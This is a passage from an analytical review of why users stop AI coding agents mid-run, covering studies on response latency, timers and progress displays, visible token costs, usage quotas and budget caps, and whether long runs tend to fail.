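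*SWE-chat* may already contain enough material. If the 4.5% rate applies to all its agents, the dataset has about 10,000 interruptions. If Anthropic's share for slowness also applies, roughly 1,750 of those were stops for slowness. The messages are public, so researchers could classify the reasons. Baumann and colleagues report that a later benchmark, SWE-Together, has turned *SWE-chat* sessions into tasks that an agent can carry out again. Sessions that users abandoned completely would still be missing.

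An experiment could avoid much of this work by changing only the agent's speed. Anthropic mentions a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version. The company would need to assign the speed at random, because impatient users are probably more likely to choose the fast mode, which would make a comparison based on users' own choices misleading. With random assignment, the model should make the same mistakes in both groups, so any additional stops in the slower group would be due to the wait.

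## How waiting and time displays affect patience

The closest published evidence to an experiment on an agent's speed comes from chatbots. One team studied natural slowdowns and another added delays on purpose. Their results show how people react to waits of up to about two minutes. Neither team measured whether people cut an answer short, so the results can't explain the 17% of interruptions that Anthropic attributes to slowness.

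### Slow answers on busy days

Hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write, and people who ask them probably have more to ask afterwards. Comparing people who got slow answers with people who got fast ones therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of waiting. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) avoided this problem by using delays caused by congestion. When a provider is overloaded, everyone who uses its model waits longer, whatever they asked.

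Most of Chen and colleagues' evidence comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and see both answers side by side. For each of 324,029 conversations, they calculated how much longer the answers took than normal for those models and that amount of text. They also measured how slow the same models were for other visitors on the same day. Other visitors' waits should be unrelated to what this visitor asked or how good the answer was. So if visitors ask fewer follow-up questions when their models are slow for everybody, the wait is the likely reason.

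Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and each doubling of the first wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. That estimate uses all the variation in speed. Using only the variation caused by congestion gives nearly the same estimate, 1.4 points, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero. The congestion estimate may also reflect more than the wait for an answer, because answers contained somewhat less reasoning on congested days and an overloaded server could have slowed the whole website.

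The average also hides how little most waits mattered:

| Conversations, ranked by how slow the answers were | Median wait | Follow-up questions, compared with the fastest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest eight tenths | 10 to 40 seconds | Within half a point |
| Ninth tenth | 55 seconds | 0.9 points lower |
| Slowest tenth | 111 seconds | 3.6 points lower |

Within the slowest fifth, each further doubling of the wait came with a drop of about 3.5 points. These comparisons use all the variation in speed, so differences between questions are more likely to distort them. The ranking is also relative to what was normal for each model and answer length, so people may have disliked waits of around a minute or more, or waits that seemed far too long for the answer they got.

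The second dataset, WildChat, covers ordinary use of ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025 through a free website that collected conversations with users' consent. It includes almost 4.4 million replies, half of which took 6 seconds or less. Chen and colleagues compared models that people were using in the same hour and again found that slower replies made users less likely to continue. Each doubling of the reply time lowered the chance of continuing by roughly one percentage point, from a base of 39.2%.

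But most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, where compar:IA's visitors had hardly reacted. The congestion estimate was also clear only for the older GPT-3.5 models, with no detectable effect for GPT-4-class models, which wrote most of the replies. Waiting discouraged people a little in both datasets, but the data don't show a common point at which people lose patience.

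Deciding not to ask again also differs from stopping an agent. The visitor already has an answer, may be happy with it and loses nothing by leaving, whereas someone who presses Esc cuts off work in progress. Both datasets contain only completed answers, so they omit anyone who gave up halfway through one. Chen and colleagues compare the decision they measured to a customer deciding whether to come back after a bad wait, rather than whether to leave the queue.

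The closest equivalent among agent users is a developer who waits through a slow turn, reads the result and doesn't send another message. That developer has lost patience without interrupting the agent. If the chatbot results carry over to agents, slow responses will also lead people to give agents fewer tasks.

### Delays added on purpose

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that waiting had no measurable effect on how people used a chatbot. In the experiment, 240 paid participants completed three short tasks with a chatbot, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email to a friend. The software delayed the first word of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then displayed the rest at the same pace for everyone. The length of the delay made little difference to how many prompts people sent or how often they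 copied text and started new chats. The kind of task mattered more, with people sending an average of 6.2 prompts for creative tasks and 5.1 for advice.

The delay did affect how people judged the replies. On a seven-point scale, they rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after a 2-second delay and about 6.1 after 9 or 20 seconds, although the same model wrote all of them. They also found the replies slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about three in ten took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Others worried, especially in the 20-second group, where one participant said the wait "made me question if my internet cut off".

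The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues' participants had to hand in three answers to finish a paid study, so they had more reason to keep prompting than visitors to compar:IA do. The longest delay in the experiment, 20 seconds before the first word, also falls within the range of waits that made almost no difference on compar:IA. If people start to leave after about a minute, a 20-second delay is too short to show it.

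The experiment was also probably too small to detect a 10% drop in the number of prompts, because only about 80 people experienced each delay and the number varied a lot from person to person. There were hints of such a drop, since twelve participants said they had adapted to the delay, for example by packing more into each prompt, and seven of them were in the 20-second group.

Participants in this experiment couldn't show impatience by interrupting, as an agent's user can. The interface disabled its buttons while a reply was on its way, and the functions that Tan and colleagues list don't include a way to stop it. The result is good evidence that short delays don't put people off when they have a task to finish, but it doesn't show whether they would have pressed a stop button.

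### Waits of several minutes

Agents often keep people waiting for minutes and usually show them something in the meantime. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users, most of whom often watch for errors. One of them saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped the run. The wait gave that user time to notice the mistake, but it wasn't the reason for stopping.

However, watching the agent often achieved little. Participants mostly could not make sense of its trace, the running record of its reasoning and actions. One said "I don't know what it's doing" and described just trusting it. Another watched for runs to finish but still missed the end "all the time".

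If users can't follow an agent's trace, elapsed time may be their only evidence of whether it is stuck or busy. They would then stop an agent for the same reason whether it had made an error or was just slow. They would interrupt some runs that are going well, and let others continue in the wrong folder until the wait exceeded what they consider reasonable.

Many people don't watch at all. Eleven of the 12 switched to other work during waits, and seven mentioned their phones or social media, which often held their attention for longer than they intended. Users who are reading email won't stop an agent, whether or not they would have good reason to. A display that brings them back could therefore increase interruptions even if it makes the wait more pleasant.

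Pu and colleagues built a display of this kind, a side chat that reads the agent's conversation as the agent works. It points out decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, suggests ideas to explore and answers questions, but it can't change the agent's work. They tested it with 16 people from a large technology company. Half built small web tools and half made short videos. Each participant did one task with the side chat and one without, for about 15 minutes each, with the order balanced across the group.

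| | Without the side chat | With the side chat |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Median length of a wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| How fragmented people's attention felt (1–7) | 6 | 3 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5 |

The side chat kept people's attention on the task but required more mental effort. Novelty may explain part of this, as five participants acknowledged. Pu and colleagues don't report how often people stopped the agent, so it is unknown whether the side chat changed that. Waits were about equally long with and without it, which suggests that people didn't begin stopping many runs early, but a modest change could easily go unnoticed with 119 waits in total.

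The instructions also made giving up less likely. Participants could do whatever they normally do during a wait, as long as they kept the agent running and its page open. That is reasonable for a study of attention, but a study of patience would need to observe whether people give up.

The interviews suggest that the side chat might lead users to stop the agent more often because of errors. Six participants said it helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised partway through that the agent was building the wrong kind of game and was "able to intervene". In the version without the side chat, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

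At the same time, people who are busy with something useful may be less likely to stop an agent out of boredom. One participant said the wait went by much more quickly with the side chat. The two effects would push the number of interruptions in opposite directions, so a study that counted only the total might find no change even if the reasons for stopping had shifted a great deal.

### What agents show while they work

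Some commercial agents already display each step as it happens. *Steering*, a product page from the workplace agent company Dust, describes a live list of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, searches and file operations. Users can click on any action to inspect it and can message the agent while it runs. The list replaces a single indicator that showed only that the agent was working.

Claude Code has a transcript viewer, which opens with Ctrl+O. Anthropic also offers an optional feature somewhat like the side chat. During longer tasks, a second agent occasionally rereads the conversation and may show a short note about something the user could have missed, such as a trade-off Claude made without mentioning it. Each check uses tokens, so the user pays a little more for this information.

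A list of steps still doesn't show how much work is left. Users may see that the agent has done fourteen things, but not whether the task needs fifteen or fifty. A plan written in advance would help only if the agent kept to it, and agents often discover more work along the way. The display can't simply add a forecast either, because Pu and colleagues' predictions of waiting time were poor.

Impatient Claude Code users have alternatives to Esc. They can type a request for whatever the agent has found so far and press Ctrl+Enter. According to Anthropic, if the agent is running a command that can move to the background, the command keeps going and the agent reads the message in the same turn. If the agent is only writing a response, Ctrl+Enter interrupts it. Users can also type /btw to ask a side question during a task, according to Anthropic's list of commands. Controls like these could replace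 some interruptions, so a fall in the use of Esc wouldn't necessarily mean that users had become more patient.

No published experiment appears to vary an agent's time or progress display and measure how often people stop it. Several similar experiments measured other outcomes. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built a clearer display of agents' traces and found that people identified the key elements 38% faster. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 people use an in-car assistant that either announced its planned steps and intermediate results or stayed silent until its final answer. *Watching AI Think* (2026) varied the visible "thinking" of a chatbot that discussed personal problems and found differences in how empathetic and trustworthy it seemed.

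The side-chat test happened to compare two displays. The coding tool showed a live trace and a growing web page, while the video tool showed little more than a spinner until the clip was ready. Without the side chat, people switched away much more during the video tasks than during the coding tasks. But different people did the two kinds of task, and videos may be duller to wait for, so the display isn't the only possible explanation.

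The best experiment on timers themselves is Tan and Nov's *Counting the Wait* (2026). They gave 425 people 30 questions about pictures of coloured shapes and made them wait 10, 30 or 60 seconds halfway through. The screen showed a countdown of the time remaining, a count of the time elapsed or no time at all. An agent's stopwatch would look like the elapsed-time version, which counts up without showing when the wait will end.

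People who saw the countdown reported more frustration than people who saw the elapsed time (30.7 against 24.1 on a scale of 0 to 100) and found the session less pleasant. This is surprising, because knowing when a wait will end ought to be reassuring. A countdown that starts at 60 may make it obvious that a whole minute remains. Waits with no display felt slightly longer than waits with a countdown, and waits with an elapsed-time display didn't differ clearly from either. The timers didn't significantly affect how well people did on the remaining questions.

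These differences are small, and Tan and Nov tested about a dozen outcomes, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance. Participants were asked about frustration at the end of the session, not during the wait. The screen moved on by itself, so they had no decision to make about stopping. The analysis also excluded 165 people who answered fewer than 80% of the questions. Many of them may just have been slow, but anyone who lost patience and gave up would have been in that group.

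A company that operates an agent could easily run the missing experiment by randomly assigning each user a stopwatch, a list of steps or a plain activity indicator, and recording when they press Esc. It would have to keep prices the same throughout, since seeing a bill could also affect users' patience.

### What a stopwatch might do to patience

Until someone runs that experiment, research on other kinds of waiting gives some idea of what to expect. Of this research, the work on queues suggests the worst results for a timer that counts up. Chen and colleagues cite two studies in which longer waits led people to give up, one of callers to a call centre (Zeynep Akşin and colleagues, 2013) and one of emergency patients (Robert Batt and Christian Terwiesch, 2015). If agent users behave like callers, more of them will leave as the number on the timer grows.

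People waiting for an AI agent may have better reasons to leave than callers on hold. A caller in an orderly telephone queue gets closer to the front every minute, but the longer an agent has been running, the more time it tends to still need.

The median turn in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes. If a turn always had an even chance of finishing in the next 45 seconds, however long it had already run, half of all turns would still be going after 45 seconds, a quarter after 90 seconds, and one in a thousand after ten such intervals, or about seven and a half minutes. The chance of finishing soon must therefore fall as turns get longer, at least on average. A turn that has run for ten minutes is probably less likely to finish soon than one that has just started, even if a user watching the timer thinks the agent must be nearly done.

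A longer expected wait makes continuing more burdensome for a user who has to sit through it, but it is unrelated to whether the run will succeed.

Announcing a delay at the start of a call should affect patience differently from showing a timer that counts up. A caller who hears that the wait will be ten minutes can hang up or stay, and has little reason to reconsider after four minutes. A user watching a timer isn't told how long the run will take, and faces the same decision at every glance. If the user has even a small chance of giving up at each glance, a more prominent timer would draw more glances and lead to more stops in runs of the same length.

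A popular theory in psychology also predicts that a visible clock makes a wait feel longer. It compares the sense of time to a counter that runs faster when people pay attention to time. But Tan and Nov found that 60-second waits felt no longer with a stopwatch than without one. Over ten minutes, the effect could be stronger, or people could stop looking at the clock.

Research on progress bars gives less reason for concern, but it doesn't transfer easily to a stopwatch. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which more people kept waiting when the bar started fast and ended slowly. Other studies found that people preferred a steady bar. A progress bar encourages people by showing them getting closer to the end, which a timer with no known end can't do.

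A simple sign that the system is working may not be enough either. Maslych and colleagues had people talk to virtual reality characters who took between 1.5 and 6.5 seconds to reply. A loading icon with a sound made no significant difference to how people experienced the delay, but a character seemed quicker to respond when it struck a thoughtful pose and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Those waits were very short, so the result only hints that a stopwatch or spinner would do little to calm someone who has waited several minutes for an agent.

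Even if a designer found a progress bar that kept people waiting, it wouldn't necessarily help them. A bar that starts fast whatever the agent is doing would make users more patient with hopeless runs as well as good ones. This hardly matters for an ordinary download, which will almost certainly finish. But an agent's run may fail, and the user pays for the extra minutes.

Ryan Buell and Michael Norton's *The Labor Illusion* (2011) suggests that people care more about what they can see happening than about how long they wait. Chen and colleagues summarise its experiments, in which people used simulated travel and dating websites. Those who watched a display of the site's work while they waited valued the service more than those who got identical results immediately. This effect came from the display rather than the amount of work behind it. People who saw the display valued the service more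 at every wait from 10 to 60 seconds, but the value tended to fall as the wait grew.

Chen and colleagues found something similar with chatbots. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared in full within a fraction of a second, while new answers appeared gradually. Visitors then voted for the answer they preferred. The same stored texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually but only 29% when they appeared at once, and visitors more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. However, answers that took longer than usual to appear didn't win more votes. Visitors may have thought more effort went into the gradual version, or they may just have found it easier to read.

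On this evidence, a stopwatch alone probably won't make users more patient with an agent, because it shows time passing but no work. A list of steps should do better, but it could make users just as patient with an agent that is making no progress. An agent that keeps opening the same three files produces many visible steps, while one waiting for a normal ten-minute test suite shows almost nothing. If users judge by visible activity, they may wait for the first agent and stop the second.

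## How visible prices and usage limits affect stopping

Seeing a running cost may affect people's patience differently from seeing elapsed time, because stopping an agent saves the money it would have spent next. No published study seems to have measured whether people stop agents more often when they can see a price. Most existing evidence is about decisions people make before or after a run, such as whether to use the agent and whether to keep its code.

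### Two responses to token costs

Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own AI tools, in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Concern about cost had opposite effects on two of the developers they watched. One preferred to make small fixes by hand and asked, "Why waste tokens for that small issue?" Another accepted doubtful code to avoid wasting tokens, planning to repair any bugs later.

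Neither developer interrupted an agent. One made fixes by hand without starting a turn, partly because explaining a fix would have taken as long as making it. The other accepted doubtful code after the agent had finished. In the only interruption the paper describes, a developer halted the agent because its reasoning had gone wrong.

Both habits could still change how often people stop agents. If people do small jobs themselves, more of the jobs they give agents will be long ones, and long turns give people more time to lose patience. Interruptions per turn could then rise even if nobody had become less patient. Reluctance to waste tokens can reduce interruptions, because it can lead people to let a doubtful run continue.

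Keeping doubtful code can also be sensible if repairing it costs less than replacing it. Suppose an attempt cost $3, another would cost the same, and the developer's time is worth $60 an hour. A two-minute repair costs $2, so the developer should keep the code. A ten-minute repair costs $10, so it is cheaper to try again, provided the new attempt is likely to work. The $3 already spent makes no difference in either case. Developers who talk about wasted tokens might be making this calculation or ignoring it, and it's impossible to tell which from one remark in an interview.

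Many of the surveyed developers spent their own money on AI tools. About 21% paid the full cost themselves, 20% split it with an employer and 35% had an employer who paid for everything. Personal spending was mostly low, with 23% of respondents spending $1 to $20 a month, 16% spending $21 to $50 and 9% spending more. About two thirds of those the question applied to thought the money was well spent. Latif and colleagues suspect that cost matters more to these developers than to developers in places where subscriptions take a smaller share of income. They don't report whether developers who paid for themselves behaved differently from those whose employers paid.

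The developers couldn't see the cost on the screen when they made their decisions, so they were also reacting to guesses based on provider dashboards and billing cycles. One survey respondent switched to a cheaper model towards the end of each cycle.

Users' guesses about how they are charged can be completely wrong. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) describes a team that worked to reduce its token use because it mistakenly thought it was paying per token. Its coding agent ran on a flat monthly subscription, so the effort saved no money. A study comparing metered customers with subscribers would therefore need to check both what people pay and what they think they pay.

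### Showing the cost in advance

One obvious remedy is to show people the cost in advance. *Tokalator* (Farajijobehdar, Köseoğlu Sarı and colleagues, 2026) presents an extension for the VS Code editor that tracks how many tokens a conversation is using. One of its commands estimates the cost of the next message before the user sends it. Fifty software engineers used the extension for at least one working day and then answered a ten-item survey.

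The preview was the most popular feature, and 82% of participants named it. Some discovered that a single message could use more than 6,000 tokens and changed their prompts. One found that a fixed set of instructions was adding 4,800 tokens every time, cut it by 60% and reported a noticeable fall in daily costs.

Farajijobehdar and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to efficient use is a lack of real-time feedback. Their evidence is weak because the participants volunteered, there was no comparison group, and the survey relied on what people said rather than on their spending before and after. The team also built the tool and plans to sell a version with extra features. They support the broader claim that visible costs change how people use a service by citing a work on pricing language models, which they describe elsewhere as formal theory. A controlled experiment with 20 to 30 people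 was still in progress. The survey did not measure whether people stopped agents.

At least 64% of participants used GitHub Copilot, since that share noticed a mismatch between Copilot's model and the one the extension displayed. At the time, Copilot charged a list price of 4 cents per request, regardless of how many tokens the request used, so a shorter prompt would have left these users' bills unchanged. If they shortened their prompts anyway, they were responding to the displayed token count rather than a price they paid, much like the team on the flat subscription.

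The preview also suits a chatbot better than an agent. It adds up the tokens in the user's open files and some fixed estimates, including 800 tokens for each earlier exchange and 4,000 for the reply. That is reasonable for a single question and answer, but an agent may call the model 50 more times. At $5 per million tokens, a 6,000-token message costs 3 cents, about a tenth of the 33 cents that Zhu and colleagues calculated for the median agent turn.

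### How an agent's meter differs from other meters

People enjoy a service less when they can watch the charge rise, which economists call the "taximeter effect". It is one reason people choose flat fees even when paying by use would cost them less. If the effect carries over to AI agents, customers who pay by use will interrupt the same run sooner than subscribers.

Research on financial products suggests that people can respond to how a charge is shown as well as to its size. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) cites a field experiment by Bertrand and Morse (2011) in which payday-loan customers changed their behavior after seeing their accumulated fees in a form that was easier to interpret. But in experiments with index funds, making fees easier to find didn't always lead people to choose the cheapest fund. By analogy, showing agent users a total in dollars might affect them more than showing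 a count of tokens, but it might also have no effect.

Bai and colleagues point out that people who use coding agents don't know the final cost until the task ends, and pay even if it fails. Both facts make an agent's running cost harder to act on than most visible prices. Borrowers and investors, for example, can look up the fee before they commit.

Half of a bug fix may be worth nothing, and the amount an agent has spent so far doesn't show how much the other half will cost. Agents can't supply that figure either, because they forecast their own costs badly. A taxi passenger, by contrast, knows the destination, can roughly predict the fare, and is closer to home even after getting out halfway. A household that sees a high reading on its electricity display can turn off a heater and keep the warmth it has already paid for, and a family about to reach its broadband data cap can watch half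 a film now and the rest next month.

The total also leaves out the cost of failed runs. Suppose a run costs $2 on average and succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who retries until one succeeds will pay an average of $2 ÷ 0.6 = $3.33 per solved task. The meter shows $2 at the end of a typical run, whether or not it worked, so users who judge by it will underestimate the cost of a solved task.

Averages from past runs would help predict token use on routine tasks, but less so on very long ones. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that early runs on SWE-Marathon, a test of long tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens, and a few used far more. Even a correct token forecast would leave the cost uncertain. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, 27.2 million input tokens would cost $5.44 if they all came from the cache and $109 if none did.

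In Claude Code, the /usage command shows an estimated cost for the current session, calculated at list prices unless the user's organisation has set its own rates. Anthropic notes that this figure isn't relevant to subscribers' bills. The relevant measure for subscribers is the bar on the same screen that shows how much of their allowance they have used.

### How usage limits work

Subscriptions with usage quotas are now common. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) found that 16 of 29 AI-native products sold them, more than used any other form of pricing. Subscriptions have also become harder to distinguish from metered billing. *Vibe Coding* (2026) explains that many paid plans include credits that run down as the customer uses the best models.

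Most paid Claude plans have one allowance that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. The two more expensive plans, Max and Ultra, have a separate weekly limit for Claude Fable. Subscribers who turn on usage credits can continue past a limit at standard per-token prices until they reach a monthly spending limit or run out of prepaid balance.

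GitHub Copilot began charging by the token on June 1, 2026, in credits worth one cent each. Before that, a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the same, which GitHub (2026) called unsustainable. The $10 plan includes $10 of credits a month, and the $39 plan includes $39. If Copilot turns cost as much as the Claude Code and Codex turns that Zhu and colleagues priced, $10 would pay for about 30 turns at the median cost or 10 at the average cost.

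| Limit | When work stops | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's five-hour limit | The current allowance runs out | Wait for the reset, or pay for credits |
| Claude's weekly limit | The week's allowance runs out | Wait for up to a week, or pay for credits |
| Copilot's monthly credits | The month's credits run out | Wait for the next month, upgrade, or set a budget for extra credits |
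| Copilot's session limit | One session reaches an amount the user chose | Raise the limit and continue |
| An employer's cap | The developer or the organisation reaches its budget | Ask an administrator, or wait |

GitHub's switch from charging per request to charging credits gave Copilot users a new reason to stop a running agent. Under the old pricing, letting the agent continue cost nothing extra, and restarting it could use up another request. Now each further round costs credits, so stopping the agent saves money. Users who ran out of premium requests could also continue on a cheaper model, but users who run out of credits have to pay more or stop.

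### Saving an allowance early

People may start to economise long before they reach a limit. The day after Copilot's new billing began, Ramel (2026), in *Slammed by Copilot Usage-Based Billing on Day 1*, described facing a $180 bill for June and planned to try a prompt with added cost controls. These would tell the agent to keep progress updates short, avoid rescanning unchanged files, and stop after finishing the task. The last instruction could reduce the need to press Esc, because the agent would be less likely to continue once the useful work was done.

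In Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026), some users reported using up a month's allowance in less than a day. TechSpot reported that many developers were reconsidering how and how often they used AI. These accounts come from people upset enough to post about their bills, so they don't show how the average user responded. No published figures show whether Copilot users began sending fewer requests, choosing cheaper models or stopping more runs.

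*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that price-sensitive users may spread their work over several free accounts. This lets them avoid a usage limit without cutting back. In the logs of one account, it could look as if they gave up halfway through a task, even though they continued it in another account.

An allowance that expires can also make people less careful about how much they use. Someone with half of a week's allowance left on the last day has little reason to stop a slow agent, because unused capacity disappears at the reset. *When Less Is More* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people manage their use this way, although it studied a quota rather than a limit. A firm set employees a monthly minimum number of AI queries. When the minimum was 200, 12% of employees who used the system submitted exactly 200 queries. After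 the firm lowered it to 100, 11% submitted exactly 100. Use rose towards the end of the month under both quotas, so employees were clearly keeping track of both the quota and the date.

### Stopping as the limit approaches

No study appears to have measured whether people stop more runs when their usage allowance is nearly gone. A user with 5% of a five-hour allowance left has little reason to stop a run if the allowance resets in ten minutes, because using it up would mean waiting ten minutes at most. If the reset is four hours away, the user has more reason to stop the run and save the 5% for something more important. A study of this effect would therefore have to record the time until the reset as well as the percentage left.

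A study of how usage limits affect stopping would also have to record what the user saw. Claude shows messages such as "Approaching session limit", sometimes with the percentage used, according to Anthropic's *Understand Claude error messages*. For subscribers who have turned on paid credits, the warning can stay on the screen while the credits take over, and Anthropic acknowledges that this can look like being cut off. A user who misreads it might stop a run that would have continued normally. Copilot also prompts users to upgrade as they approach their limits, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*.

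In companies, the person using an agent may get less information about usage than the person who pays for it. Administrators receive an email when a Copilot user nears an individual budget, according to GitHub (2026). Many business users without such a budget couldn't see their own monthly usage until July 20, seven weeks after metered billing began, according to GitHub's *Copilot users can now see AI credits used per billing cycle* (2026). During June, those users could hardly have stopped agents because of a usage total on their screens, though they may well have worried about the bill.

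### Running out in the middle of a task

When an allowance runs out, the system halts the agent whether or not the user wants it to. A blog post from Kurrent, a software company, describes a session in which Claude Code was working out how to fix a test when it reached the organisation's monthly spending limit. The writer had no warning and estimated that the work was 80% done. The agent had already worked out what the remaining 20% required, but the writer could not continue the session. This is a single anecdote, and nobody has published how often it happens.

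Northwestern University gives each Copilot user a monthly limit so that a few heavy users can't use up the shared pool. It expects the limit to affect fewer than 10% of users, and anyone who reaches it has to wait until the next month. A developer can also lose access because of what other people have spent. In an example from news.baeke.info (2026), someone has $10 left in a personal Copilot budget but their company has only $1 left for extra usage, and the company's limit applies first.

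A cap can also fail by blocking people who are within their budget. Some Copilot customers who had used up their June budgets stayed blocked for up to 13 hours after the new month began on July 1. GitHub's *Delays in copilot budget limits resets for some users* (2026) attributes this to outdated budget records.

Providers have begun to soften the effect of usage limits. In August 2026, Anthropic added an option to Claude Code's desktop app to retry the interrupted turn once the five-hour limit resets, though not after a weekly limit (Anthropic, 2026). The user still has to wait but doesn't have to remember to return. The retry may cost more than the interrupted turn would have, because the prompt cache will usually have expired.

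A user who sees that 2% of the allowance is left might press Esc, and the log would record that a person stopped the agent. If the user waited another minute and the allowance ran out, the log would record a limit instead, though the reason for stopping would be nearly the same. A study that counted only keypresses would therefore miss the stops recorded as limits.

### What GitHub's changes could reveal

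GitHub probably already has the data to measure some of these effects. Between June and September 2026 it changed the price, the display and the size of the allowance on different dates:

| Date | Change | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Monthly subscribers began paying by the token | Annual subscribers, who kept paying by the request |
| July 20 | Business users without a personal budget could see their usage | Business users with a budget, who already saw a percentage |
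| September 1 | A promotion ended, cutting the Business plan's credits from $30 to $19 per user | The same users in August |

If monthly subscribers began to interrupt more turns in June and annual subscribers didn't, metered billing would be the likely cause. The comparison is imperfect, because annual subscribers may be more committed users, and on the same day GitHub increased the number of requests that some models used up on annual plans. But annual subscribers still paid nothing extra for letting a run continue.

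The July change is the most useful for studying visible prices because users began to see a number while the price stayed the same. The end of the promotion would show how a smaller allowance affects stopping when neither the price nor the display changes, but companies pool their credits, so some users may not have noticed. GitHub hasn't published interruption rates for any of these periods. The 4.5% rate from the public log *SWE-chat* covers Claude Code, so it can't replace the missing GitHub figures.

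### Hard caps and warnings

Complaints about surprise Copilot bills led to both warnings for users and limits that stop the work. *GitHub Copilot Bills Hit $800* describes a June update to Visual Studio that added real-time usage alerts, and in July GitHub introduced limits on what an agent can spend in one session.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that warnings aren't enough. A warning email sent at midnight is useless to someone who is asleep while a program spends hundreds or thousands of dollars. He proposes that services which charge by use should cut customers off at a set amount unless they choose otherwise. Customers could remove the cap by ticking a clear box that makes them responsible for any further charges.

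Willison is mainly concerned with the paid services that agents make it easy to set up, such as web hosting and storage, rather than with the agents' own tokens. His argument applies most directly to agents that run unattended. Claude subscriptions already have something like his default, since a plan stops at its limit and charges nothing more unless the subscriber has turned on paid credits. Copilot is less consistent. According to news.baeke.info, personal budgets always stop the work, but group and company budgets let extra charges accumulate unless an administrator changes a setting.

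The main objection to hard caps is that they halt useful work. Willison responds that most businesses would prefer errors in their applications to an unexpected bill of $10,000 or more. That is convincing for very large bills, but most caps on agents are much lower. Sanfilippo (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, warns that giving every developer the same cap can reduce the productivity gains from Copilot.

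According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026), a sponsored article by the technology company HPE similarly reports that the heaviest users on a licence consume about 450 times as much as the lightest, and argues that spending alone isn't enough to distinguish runaway loops from valuable work. HPE's figures deserve some caution because it recommends running routine work on a company's own machines and has a business interest in that. But if use is even roughly that uneven, a cap that most people never notice could constantly stop a few users, who might be either the most wasteful or the most productive.

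Whether a cap or a warning is better depends largely on whether anyone is watching. Suppose an agent has spent $50. One in ten such runs is stuck in a loop, and the other nine need another $10 to produce a result worth $40. Overnight, a loop would waste another $500 before its owner woke up. During the day, the owner would see a warning and stop it after another $20. If a cap at $50 ends the run and the unfinished work has no value, the average effects per run are:

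| | Owner asleep | Owner at the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Waste the cap prevents | $50 | $2 |
| Gain the cap gives up | $27 | $27 |

The cap is worth having overnight, but during the day a warning is much better. This result depends on how often runs get stuck in loops. If only one run in a hundred were stuck, the cap would prevent $5 of waste but give up almost $30 of gain, so it would lose money overall even at night. People who want protection from a rare disaster might still choose it as insurance.

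Much of the conflict disappears if the cap pauses the agent instead of ending the run. Copilot's session limits, introduced on July 1, do this for people working with the agent directly (GitHub, *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK*, 2026). When the agent reaches the limit, it wraps up and asks whether the user wants to raise the limit. If the user does, it continues from the same place. GitHub calls this a soft cap because the agent finishes its current response and can slightly overspend, whereas Willison uses "soft" for email warnings. In automated runs, the limit ends the run because nobody is there to answer.

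These limits are optional, and without one Copilot works until it finishes or the user intervenes. A pause at the limit also interrupts people who would have been happy to let the agent continue. If pauses happen too often, users may start approving more spending without looking, or set the limit so high that it never takes effect. A well-timed pause lets users decide on further spending without having watched the whole run, but they still have to judge whether an agent that has already used its budget is likely to succeed with more.

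## Whether long and expensive runs are more likely to fail

On programming tests, an agent that has already used a lot of time and money is more likely to fail than one that has just started. How much more likely depends on the task, the model and how unusually long or expensive the run is. Many successful runs are also long, and most failed runs are of ordinary length.

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent gets the code and a description of the problem, works alone, and succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. Because nobody interrupts these runs, researchers know how each one ended and can work out afterwards what a stopping rule would have done. The results therefore apply to automatic stopping rules rather than to people's decisions to interrupt an agent.

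### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

A run can be expensive because the task is hard or because this attempt is going badly. Bai and colleagues could separate these causes because they ran each model four times on every problem. Problems that used more tokens had lower success rates, and this held across the models.

However, the pattern mostly disappeared among the four attempts at the same problem. Success rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. Success did fall at the high end when the attempts were ranked by output tokens alone. A high cost is therefore mainly a sign of a hard problem, and only weakly a sign that another attempt would have done better.

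The difference matters to users who already know something about the task. Suppose easy tasks succeed 90% of the time and usually take five minutes, while hard tasks succeed 40% of the time and usually take twenty. Someone who knows nothing about the task should become more pessimistic if the agent is still running after ten minutes, because the task is probably hard. A developer who already knew the task was hard would have put the chance of success at 40% before the run, and learns little from the wait.

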